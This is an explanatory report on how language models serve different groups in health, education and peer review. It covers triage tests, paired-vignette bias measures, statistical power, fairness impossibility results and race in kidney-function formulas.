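# Language technologies in health, science and education: testing and improving how well they serve different groups of people

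## How language systems are used in health, science and education

Language technologies are computer systems that process or produce human language. Older ones did one narrow job, such as checking spelling or turning speech into text. Most new ones run on language models, so a single system can explain a blood test, comment on an essay and look for mistakes in a research paper. Users differ in language, schooling, race, sex, age, disability and many other ways, and a system that works well on average can still work badly for some of them. Researchers who study this problem ask how much performance differs between groups, which differences are unjustified, what causes them and what reduces them.

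### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a program that learns to write or judge text from a very large body of text, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education, explains that this body of text includes textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can produce new text by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again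 from the longer text.

At this stage the model only continues text. It might respond to a question about headaches with a good answer or with more questions about headaches, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore add preference training. They show human raters two or more answers to the same request and ask which is better. Usually they then train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and use its scores to train the language model to give the kind of answers raters preferred. Much of a chatbot's style comes from this step, including how long its answers are and when it declines to answer.

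A prompt is the text that the model receives and responds to. It contains the user's question and often the earlier conversation, any files the user has attached, and standing instructions, normally hidden from the user, from the company that sells the product. The output depends on the whole prompt, so a spelling mistake, a dialect word or a mention of the user's age can in principle change the answer.

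Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The headline result is normally an average over all the tasks, which can hide how much a model's answers vary. *HALF* (2025) is a fairness evaluation that sorts uses of language models by how severe the harm from a mistake would be. In its comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.5% on BiasMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, but its results moved by 14.39% on average when the framing of the questions invited a common error of clinical reasoning. This was the largest change of any model tested. Because only the framing changed, the figure doesn't measure how the model treats any group of patients, but it does mean that a good score is weak evidence that a model's answers are consistent.

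### Chest pain, an essay and a conference paper

A person with chest pain who isn't sure whether it is serious might tell a chatbot that the pain began an hour after dinner and is worse lying down, and ask whether to go to hospital. The chatbot lists possible causes, from heartburn to a heart attack, and advises how urgently to get help. Medical staff call sorting patients by urgency "triage". Telling someone to wait when they need emergency care is under-triage, and telling someone with heartburn to call an ambulance is over-triage.

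Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of how well ChatGPT Health, a consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026, judges how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers, at a New York medical school, wrote 60 cases in 21 specialties, and three physicians decided the right level of urgency for each, using the guidelines of 56 medical societies. The team ran every case under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 exchanges, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance or transport. The product did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended less urgent care than was needed in more than half of the cases that the physicians judged to be emergencies. The test covered one version of the product, early in 2026, and the researchers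 wrote the prompts themselves, so it does not show how well the product works when members of the public describe their own symptoms. For chest pain, the researchers advise people to seek medical care directly rather than rely on a chatbot alone.

Many people ask chatbots about their health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, put monthly use of AI for health information at 29%, up from 17% two years before. OpenAI's own figure for people seeking health information, soon after the launch of ChatGPT Health, was about 40 million a day.

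Better-off people use chatbots for health more. Pew Research Center found that 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults use them this way, and the split by schooling was similar (44% of college graduates, 23% of people with a high school education or less). Poorer people may still depend more on the quality of the answers, since someone who asks a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor presumably has no doctor to check what it tells them. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), one in five of those who used AI for health named trouble affording or reaching care as a major reason, and the share was larger among young and lower-income people.

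In education, a teacher with thirty essays to mark might paste one into a chatbot with the assignment and the rubric (a list of scoring criteria) and ask for comments that a 14-year-old could use. Within seconds, the chatbot produces a draft stating that the argument is clear, the second paragraph lacks evidence and the conclusion repeats the introduction. The teacher may check the draft against their own reading of the essay or pass it on unchanged.

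Gallup polling found that 59% of US school educators used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year, and that 64% of these users gained time for the parts of the job that matter most to them (Brenan, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, 2026). *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use has held steady over the past year. But the share of school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to figures from the research organisation RAND (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises*, 2026). Among 2,069 public school teachers surveyed in February and March 2026, 58% had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback (Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). Teachers in higher-income schools were somewhat more likely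 to get some kind of guidance than teachers in higher-need schools.

The scientific example is peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before publication and recommend accepting or rejecting it. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Its organisers gave every paper that reached full review one extra review written by a language model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Software converted each paper into plain text, and the model examined its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. The model could search the web for related work and run code to test the mathematics. It drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it, and people inspected outputs that a quality check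 had flagged. The system processed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar each. The reviews were clearly labelled, gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer, but the senior committee members who decided which papers went forward could read them alongside the human reviews.

Reviewers also use models on their own initiative. ICML, another large conference in the field, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using models and allowed others limited help, such as polishing their own text. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed participants afterwards for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Among the reviewers who answered, 91.5% of those allowed limited help had used a model, as had 22.5% of those under the ban. Only 1,486 people replied, from a committee of almost 20,000, and people who break a ban don't always admit it, so the 22.5% could well be too low.

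King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. A thorough, well-written review can still be biased, and they also list a worry from earlier work that models may unfairly favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame.

### Who asks, who is described, who acts

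In health, education and science, it helps to distinguish the person who asks a language system a question, the person the text is about, and the person who acts on the output. Someone asking about their own chest pain fills all three roles, but these are often different people, and a test that looks only at the person typing will miss the others. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) draws on an earlier version of this general idea, a 2019 typology by the linguist Emily Bender in which a person can have a stake in a language system directly or indirectly, by choice or without knowing it.

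A language system can serve one person well and fail another in the same task. Suppose a nurse uses a model to draft discharge instructions for an elderly man, which his daughter will follow when she looks after him. The nurse writes in her second language. If the model handles her phrasing badly, she needs four attempts where a colleague needs one, though the final instructions may be perfect and the family will never notice. The model could instead give her a fluent draft at once, but recommend weaker pain relief than it would for another patient with the same injury, because the notes mention the man's race. Or the draft could be right for him in every detail, but his daughter, who reads little English, cannot tell from it which tablets he should stop taking.

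A language system can affect people other than the person using it. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports on one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching. Teachers saved time, but their students found the AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important, and felt less motivated to learn. Surveying only the teachers would have made the trial look like a success. Peer review divides the roles further, since a reviewer queries the model, the paper's author is judged, and a committee member acts on the result.

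### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when errors are harmful, hard for the user to detect and hard to reverse. The term describes uses rather than models, because the same system might comment on a practice essay, where a bad remark does little damage, and also mark an exam that decides whether a student gets into university.

An error that keeps someone with a heart attack at home does obvious harm. The harm from errors in peer review takes longer to appear, but Kim and colleagues count reviewing as high-stakes because it influences researchers' careers, funding and future opportunities.

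Users have trouble detecting errors because they tend to ask about things they don't already know. In the older KFF poll that gave the 17% figure for monthly use, 56% of US adults were not confident that they could tell whether information from a chatbot was true or false. Fluent text makes errors harder to spot. Mount Sinai reports that ChatGPT Health's explanations often named the dangerous findings in a case but still reassured the patient. In one asthma case, the output listed early warning signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting. A frightened patient looking for the verdict might miss a contradiction that a doctor would catch. Unequal treatment is nearly impossible for any one user to notice, because each user sees only their own answer and not the one someone else would have received.

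Mistakes in health, science and education differ in how easily they can be reversed. A patient cannot recover the hours lost before treatment. Researchers can submit a rejected paper to another conference some months later, and a student can appeal against a mark if they have reason to suspect it was wrong.

### How a group comes to be served worse

Training data is the best-studied reason that language systems serve some groups worse than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on facts, languages and customs that appear rarely in the text that models learn from. Each appearance of a fact slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, so the expected push towards learning it is proportional to how often it appears. Later training on more common material can also overwrite what the model learned about a rare fact. This affects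 patients with rare diseases. In one study cited in the review, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases in the records, even when the prompt included the relevant signs. Speakers of languages with little digital text have a further disadvantage, because software designed to split English text into tokens breaks their words into many small fragments, which are harder to learn from.

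Raters' preferences are a separate source of bias, which more training text would not remove. Preference training teaches a model to produce what raters liked, so if the raters come from a narrow slice of society, the model applies their taste to everyone. Badhe and colleagues report that models tuned on human feedback shift towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people in Western countries. This finding leaves open whether a similar tilt affects what a model offers as a clear explanation of a diagnosis or as a good essay.

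The design of the product, meaning everything a company builds around the model, also affects how well it serves different people. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show users at high risk of suicide an alert with the number of a US crisis line. In Mount Sinai's test, the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives two less obvious, hypothetical examples: a tool for drafting messages to patients that words them differently for certain demographic groups, and a set-up assistant that gives large academic hospitals fuller guidance than small community clinics. The framework attributes the second to biased examples in the training data. But the designer still decides whether staff must read each message before it goes out, and whether anyone compares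 the messages that different groups receive.

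## How unequal performance is defined and measured

To find out whether a system serves some people worse than others, researchers score it separately for each group. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) call this a disaggregated evaluation in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. They argue that the idea is simple, but that the people who design the test have to make many choices, some of which affect the result. The choice of measure matters a great deal because the same set of answers can look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

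### Averages and the gaps they hide

Accuracy for a group is the share of its cases that the system gets right:

accuracy = correct answers for the group ÷ all cases from the group

The performance gap is one group's accuracy minus another's. Worst-group performance is the lowest accuracy found in any group.

Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's users get answers that are 94% accurate, and the other 10% get answers that are 74% accurate. The overall accuracy is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 74 = 92%. A developer who sees only this average has no reason to suspect a gap of 20 points, or that the smaller group gets wrong answers at more than four times the rate of the larger group. The developer also has little incentive to close the gap, because bringing the smaller group up to 94% would raise the average by only 2 points, while a three-point improvement for everyone else would raise it by 2.7.

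The gap and the worst-group figure are worth reporting together. The gap would disappear if the system got worse for the majority until everyone had 74% accuracy, but nobody would be better off. Worst-group performance would stay at 74%, showing no improvement. The weakness of the worst-group figure is that if a test includes enough small groups, one of them will probably score badly by chance.

### Paired tests: flip rate and net shift

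A gap in accuracy doesn't show that the model responds to who the user or patient is, since one group may simply bring harder questions. Paired tests deal with this by holding the question fixed. The researcher writes a vignette, makes a copy that differs only in one trait, such as the patient's gender, and compares the model's two decisions. Two measures summarise the results:

flip rate = (decisions that move towards urgent care + decisions that move away from it) ÷ all pairs

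net shift = (decisions that move towards urgent care − decisions that move away from it) ÷ all pairs

Suppose in a test of 1,000 vignettes, changing the trait moves 60 decisions towards urgent care and 20 away from it. The flip rate is 80 ÷ 1,000, or 8%, and the net shift is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If the flips had split 40 to 40, the flip rate would still be 8% but the net shift would be zero. McNemar's test, the usual statistical check here, assumes that if the trait had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would then occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tests.

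Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, ran a large test of this kind on emergency triage. They built 9,346 pairs of vignettes from the records of a Boston hospital, changing only the patient's gender and invented first name within each pair. Five models then assigned every patient an urgency level from 1 to 5. Nemotron-3-Super gave the two patients different levels in 43.8% of pairs, far more than any other model, but the differences almost cancelled out. For every 100 pairs in which the man got the less urgent level, there were 92 in which the woman did. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different levels in only 12.0% of pairs, but the woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. The net shift was therefore about 2 percentage points against men for Nemotron and more than 4 percentage points against women for DeepSeek.

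Anyone ranking the models by flip rate would therefore identify the wrong one as biased against women. Nemotron's result is still a problem, since a triage system that changes its decision in almost half of cases when the name and gender change is of little use to anyone. But this inconsistency is a different fault from bias against women and probably needs a different remedy.

A net shift can also hide opposite effects in different types of case. If a model under-triages women with chest pain and men with depression, the two effects can cancel out, so researchers need to break the results down by type of case. DeepSeek's flips on chest pain went against the woman 91 times and against the man 10 times, a much more lopsided ratio than its overall one.

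### How often answers change by chance

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions on different runs. If a researcher runs the "male" vignette once and the "female" vignette once and gets two different answers, the difference may be due to chance alone. Measuring how often answers differ by chance requires running the same prompt many times.

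Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, did this with a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in steps, judging urgency, ordering tests and prescribing. They ran each of 16 vignettes ten times, unchanged. On their main model, listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same vignette disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time. This chance rate, which they call the instability floor, was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution over controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. For the least stable model, the 8% flip rate in the example above would be well below the rate expected from chance alone.

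It is tempting to conclude that a flip rate no higher than the floor means the model is fair, but this is wrong. If a model recommends admission with probability p, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If changing the trait moves that probability from p to q, then

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

Suppose a model admits a man on 50% of runs and an otherwise identical woman on 60%. Two runs on the same person would disagree 50% of the time for the man and 48% for the woman, so the average floor is 49%. The expected flip rate between the man and the woman is 50%. The ten-point difference in treatment adds only one point to the flip rate, which few tests could detect, whereas the net shift is the full ten points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test the direction of flips and to report each flip rate beside the floor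 for the same decision.

Developers can reduce the randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. In the same study, setting it to zero removed all disagreement in three of four models running on the researchers' own computer. Outputs from a model hosted by an outside company still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. If the product that patients use runs at a higher temperature, a test at zero does not measure the product as patients use it.

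Repeating the same prompt isn't always a strict enough comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two rates. Any edit to a prompt changes its wording as well as its meaning, and models react to both. Yang and colleagues also re-examined an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons still showed a clear effect after they allowed for this general sensitivity. The same method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it isn't too strict to detect bias.

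When Young and Matthews ran about 500 triage vignettes twice through Gemini-3-Flash without changes, only 0.4% of the urgency levels differed, far below the model's flip rate of 11.7% in the main gender test. But replacing a name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed 18.5% of the levels, so the flip rate alone does not seem to be strong evidence of a gender effect. (Gemini's main test ran on a different hosting service, so the rates are not strictly comparable.) For DeepSeek, the same-gender name swap changed 9.9% of levels, not far short of the 12.0% for changing gender and name together. The flips from the name swap were evenly balanced, at 1.02 to 1, but flips went against women by 2.15 to 1 when gender and name both changed and by 1.57 to 1 when only gender changed. The direction of DeepSeek's flips is therefore much stronger grounds for calling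 it biased than their number.

### How many cases a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed is roughly

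cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where the 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% and 5%. Telling 90% accuracy from 88% takes about 3,800 cases in each group. The gap between 94% and 74% in the earlier example takes only about 50, because the required number depends on the square of the gap. With 500 cases per group, which sounds like plenty, a test has about a 17% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 88%. Five times out of six the researchers would report "no significant difference", and a reader might well take this to mean that the system treats both groups equally.

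Real tests are often too small to detect differences between groups reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models rather than language models, calculated that 8,000 patients per group would give 73% power to detect a five-point gap in error rates. The median subgroup in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, found that accuracy differed by no more than 3.5 points between language groups. The rate at which the system wrongly flagged harmless items differed by 8 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. One group contained just 12 harmless items, and the test had only about an 11% chance of reaching significance, so the result is almost no evidence for or against a real difference.

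The groups that most need separate testing are often the smallest, because a problem may appear only where two traits combine. Young and Matthews cite a study of commercial software that guessed gender from photographs, which had an error rate below 1% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. In a simulation for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted a gap of 0.15 in a subgroup. Their method found the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The researchers recommend describing a subgroup that is too small to test as unresolved rather than fair, and looking for other evidence, such as which features the system uses.

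With a limited number of cases, researchers can get more precise results by using paired tests and by sampling several answers to each question. Paired tests remove one source of noise because both versions of a vignette are equally difficult. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), written for comparing two models, accounts for both pairing and repeated sampling. Neither method helps much if the vignettes are few or unlike real cases.

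Failing to find a difference between two groups is not enough to show that they get the same treatment. Researchers can decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say two points, and then check whether the whole range of plausible values for the difference lies within that margin. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses margins of this kind and also measures how much the models vary by chance.

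### Why error rates cannot all be equal

Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed illness equally, so health researchers usually measure them separately. The miss rate is the share of ill people whom the system fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people it flags by mistake. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill, which is what a doctor or patient wants to know when an alert appears. If the illness is more common in one group than another, a system that makes both kinds of mistake cannot have equal values of all three measures across the groups, even though this seems a reasonable requirement.

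In a hypothetical example, an illness affects 10% of one group of 1,000 people and 30% of another group of the same size. A system for detecting the illness has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | 10% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 300 |
| Ill people flagged (80%) | 80 | 240 |
| All people flagged (80% of them ill) | 100 | 300 |
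| Healthy people flagged by mistake | 20 | 60 |
| All healthy people | 900 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

A healthy person in the second group is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm, although an alert is equally trustworthy in both groups and the system misses the same share of ill people. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the general equation, in which p is the prevalence, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and miss rates:

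FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different prevalence (p), their false-positive rates (FPR) must differ. Making the FPR equal makes the PPV or FNR unequal instead. Suppose the designers lower the second group's FPR to 2.2%, matching the first group's, and keep its FNR at 20%. About 16 healthy people and 240 ill people in that group then get an alert, so an alert is right 94% of the time there and 80% of the time in the first group.

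In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability, such as the probability of being ill, instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that among people in either group with a score of 30%, about 30% are ill. The second is that ill people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that healthy people do too. All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the illness is equally common in both groups.

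Let x be the average score of healthy people in a group and y the average score of ill people. Calibration means that the group's average score equals its prevalence p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can be nearly met only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

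Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Critics objected that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about which standard is better. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false-positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that designers can sometimes satisfy both standards by applying them to different outputs, so that the scores are calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates across groups. This doesn't refute the theorem, and by Chouldechova's equation the positive decisions must still be right more often in one group.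 In health, I expect the choice of standard to depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a suspected heart attack, unequal miss rates seem much worse than unequal false-alarm rates.

A model can also make biased decisions while scoring equally well for each group. In the triage test, Young and Matthews checked calibration against hospital admissions. Among patients to whom DeepSeek gave the same urgency level, the shares of women and men admitted differed by at most 1.3 points, within the 3-point limit set in advance. Yet the same model's flips ran 2.15 to 1 against women. Only about one pair in eight changed level, so even lopsided flips barely affect admission rates within a level. Admission is also a doctor's decision, and if doctors admit too few women, a system that matches their decisions equally well for both sexes will repeat the mistake. *Understanding challenges to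 the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues more generally that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities, and recommends that researchers state their assumptions about what causes the differences between groups.

### Worse service, unfair allocation and stereotyped portrayal

*Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 studies and sorts the harms they reported into three kinds. Performance disparities are differences in the quality of the output, such as a chatbot answering less accurately in one language than in another. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as scans, pain relief or university places. Representational harm means reinforcing a stereotype or lowering a group's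 standing. Several of the studies found that image generators mostly depict doctors as white men, which harms people who are not white men even if no patient receives worse treatment as a result.

Each kind of harm needs its own measure. Researchers can measure worse service by comparing accuracy across groups, because there is a right answer that everyone wants. Net shift is a suitable measure for allocation, although it doesn't show whether a difference is justified. For portrayal, a single output usually has no right answer. One picture of a white male doctor is unobjectionable, and the problem appears only when researchers count a few hundred pictures and compare them with the medical workforce or some other standard.

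Results from studies that use these different measures are hard to combine. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 of the 24 studies it reviewed found bias, but they measured it in very different ways, from accuracy scores to the adjectives that models used for women and men. The review also warns that researchers are less likely to publish negative results. The proportion of studies that found bias is therefore a poor guide to how likely a given system is to treat a given patient worse.

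### When the gap is between diseases

A system can give everyone the same answer to the same question but still answer less accurately about diseases that are common among older or minority patients. A paired test would miss this because changing the patient's age or race would not change the answer. Measuring accuracy by group could reveal the gap if each group's score were based on the questions its members actually ask.

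*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Sakib, Chisty and Zhang, 2026) compares answers from GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 48 health topics with guidance from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Its measure, VB-Score, runs from 0 to 1 and gives 30% of the weight to matching medical terms, 30% to similarity of meaning, 25% to factual consistency and 15% to matching lists. The average score was 0.304 on 19 infectious-disease topics and 0.267 on 29 chronic-disease topics. The abstract presents this 13.8% relative difference, or 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, as evidence of "condition-based algorithmic discrimination", because chronic disease is more common among older and minority people.

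The study did not test users or compare groups of people, so any conclusion about groups depends on an assumption about which topics each group asks about. Suppose that 70% of older people's questions and 50% of younger people's concern chronic disease, and that the rest concern infections. The gap between the age groups would then be about 0.7 points, which is the 3.7-point gap between topics multiplied by the 20-percentage-point difference in the share of questions about chronic disease. For the gap to reach 3.7 points, one group would have to ask only about chronic disease and the other only about infections.

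The reported gap between chronic-disease and infectious-disease topics is doubtful. The scoring software counted "myocardial infarction" as a miss where the reference text had "heart attack", and no clinicians rated the answers. Some topics are in the wrong category, with flu vaccination among the chronic-disease examples and cancer among the infectious ones. With 19 and 29 topics, a difference as large as the one reported (0.41 standard deviations) would arise by chance about 17% of the time, not the reported 2.1%. The component scores also don't match the reported totals. Applying the stated weights to them gives 0.285 and 0.273, a gap of 1.2 points.

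In the body of the paper, Sakib and colleagues say more carefully that the pattern may reflect how health bodies write their guidance and is not definitive evidence of discrimination. The possibility they raise still deserves a proper test. Researchers would need to collect questions from older and younger patients, have clinicians score the answers without knowing who had asked, and include enough people in each group to detect a gap of a point or two.

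## When people should get different answers

A paired test can show that a model's answer changes with a patient's race or sex, but someone still has to decide whether the change is a mistake. Some differences are justified, as when a pharmacist asks women, and not men, about pregnancy before recommending a drug. Yet *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward identical treatment of all groups.

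### The argument for identical answers

The reasoning behind most bias tests has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The two prompts have the same relevant content.
2. The same relevant content has one right answer.
3. So any change in the answer is an error.

The first premise is false whenever the trait matters to the question. A breast lump is much more likely to be cancer at 70 than at 25, so a model that gave both women the same advice would be wrong. Test designers reply that they choose questions to which the trait is irrelevant. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes one test in which a clinician confirmed that the right answer was the same in every version. This is a good defence of those questions, but the results don't show how the model handles questions where the trait matters.

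Adding a trait to a prompt can also bring in other information. A researcher can state that someone is Black, use a name that suggests it, or supply an earlier conversation that hints at it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares how these cues shift a model's responses, and finds that the type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. The shifts for Black and white people were almost identical when the cue was the same (a correlation of about 0.98), but the shifts for the same group under different cues had a correlation of only about 0.66.

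The objection to the second premise is that many questions have several acceptable answers. Two good doctors might choose different painkillers for the same broken wrist, and two good teachers might comment on different weaknesses in an essay. Defenders of the tests can reply that the choice between acceptable answers still shouldn't depend on race. If a model offers the stronger of two suitable painkillers to 70% of white patients and 40% of Black patients, the pattern is wrong even though each answer is acceptable. This reply seems right, but researchers who accept it have to give up the claim that any change is an error and judge the model by its net shift rather than its flip rate.

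Even when both premises hold, a changed answer doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. Identical answers can also both be wrong, so a model that gives every patient the same outdated advice will pass a paired test.

### Housing, country and first language

Suppose a hospital is discharging a patient treated for an infected leg wound. The usual plan might be to rest with the leg raised, change the dressing daily, keep the antibiotic in the fridge and expect a phone call from a nurse. A man who sleeps outdoors can do almost none of this. He may need an antibiotic that can be stored at room temperature, dressing changes at a walk-in clinic and a bed while he recovers. His housing is relevant to the advice he should get, so the first premise does not hold here.

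A model could also change his plan for a bad reason, for example by giving him weaker pain relief on the assumption that he misuses drugs. A reviewer can check whether each change follows from something he lacks or cannot do. Having no fridge is a reason for a different antibiotic, but not for weaker pain relief. The reviewer has to read the plan line by line, because a flip rate would count both changes the same way.

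The right answer can also depend on the user's country. If one country offers bowel-cancer screening from age 45 and another from 50, a 47-year-old who asks whether they are due for a test should be told "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Bui and colleagues point out that national guidelines differ even though doctors everywhere can read the same research. For example, US guidelines identify people at high risk of fractures from osteoporosis by combining bone density with a tool that uses about 10 variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, age and gender. Bui and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which ChatGPT did not reliably give the bowel-screening advice that applied in the user's country.

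Prompts often don't mention the user's country, and their language is a poor guide to it. A question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. A model could ask where the person lives, or give the rule for each likely country.

A student learning English may need the same correction as a native speaker but a different explanation. If either writes "She suggested me to go", the right version is "She suggested that I go". That correction is enough for a native speaker who made a slip, but a learner might also need to know that "suggest" doesn't follow the same pattern as "advise", and might want more examples. This help goes wrong if the model also lowers its standards and praises a weak argument, or if it guesses from a surname that the student is a learner. For example, a student called Nguyen who grew up in Leeds would get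 a grammar lesson she didn't need.

### Race in kidney-function formulas

For decades, doctors used formulas that included race, and they have since removed it from many of them. One such formula estimates the glomerular filtration rate, which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Doctors can measure this rate directly by infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly it leaves the body in urine, but they usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove.

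*Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* explains why race entered the calculation. In the study behind an early formula, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants whose kidneys filtered equally fast. Without a correction, the formula would have underestimated Black participants' kidney function, so the researchers multiplied the estimate for Black patients by a fixed number. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* gives the increase as 21.2% in the early formula and 15.9% in its 2009 successor. The stated justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, which *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls a misconception without evidence.

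The correction could delay treatment for Black patients. Suppose a clinic refers patients for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A creatinine level that gives a white patient an estimate of 18 would give a Black patient of the same age and sex an estimate of 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so the clinic would refer only the white patient.

In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations told laboratories to remove the race adjustment immediately and use a new formula fitted without it. ACP Internist's *NKF-ASN task force issues final report on use of race* (2021) explains that the adjustment may produce inaccurately high estimates for Black patients. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force compared the alternatives on six attributes, including accuracy, the consequences for care and how patient-centred each approach was.

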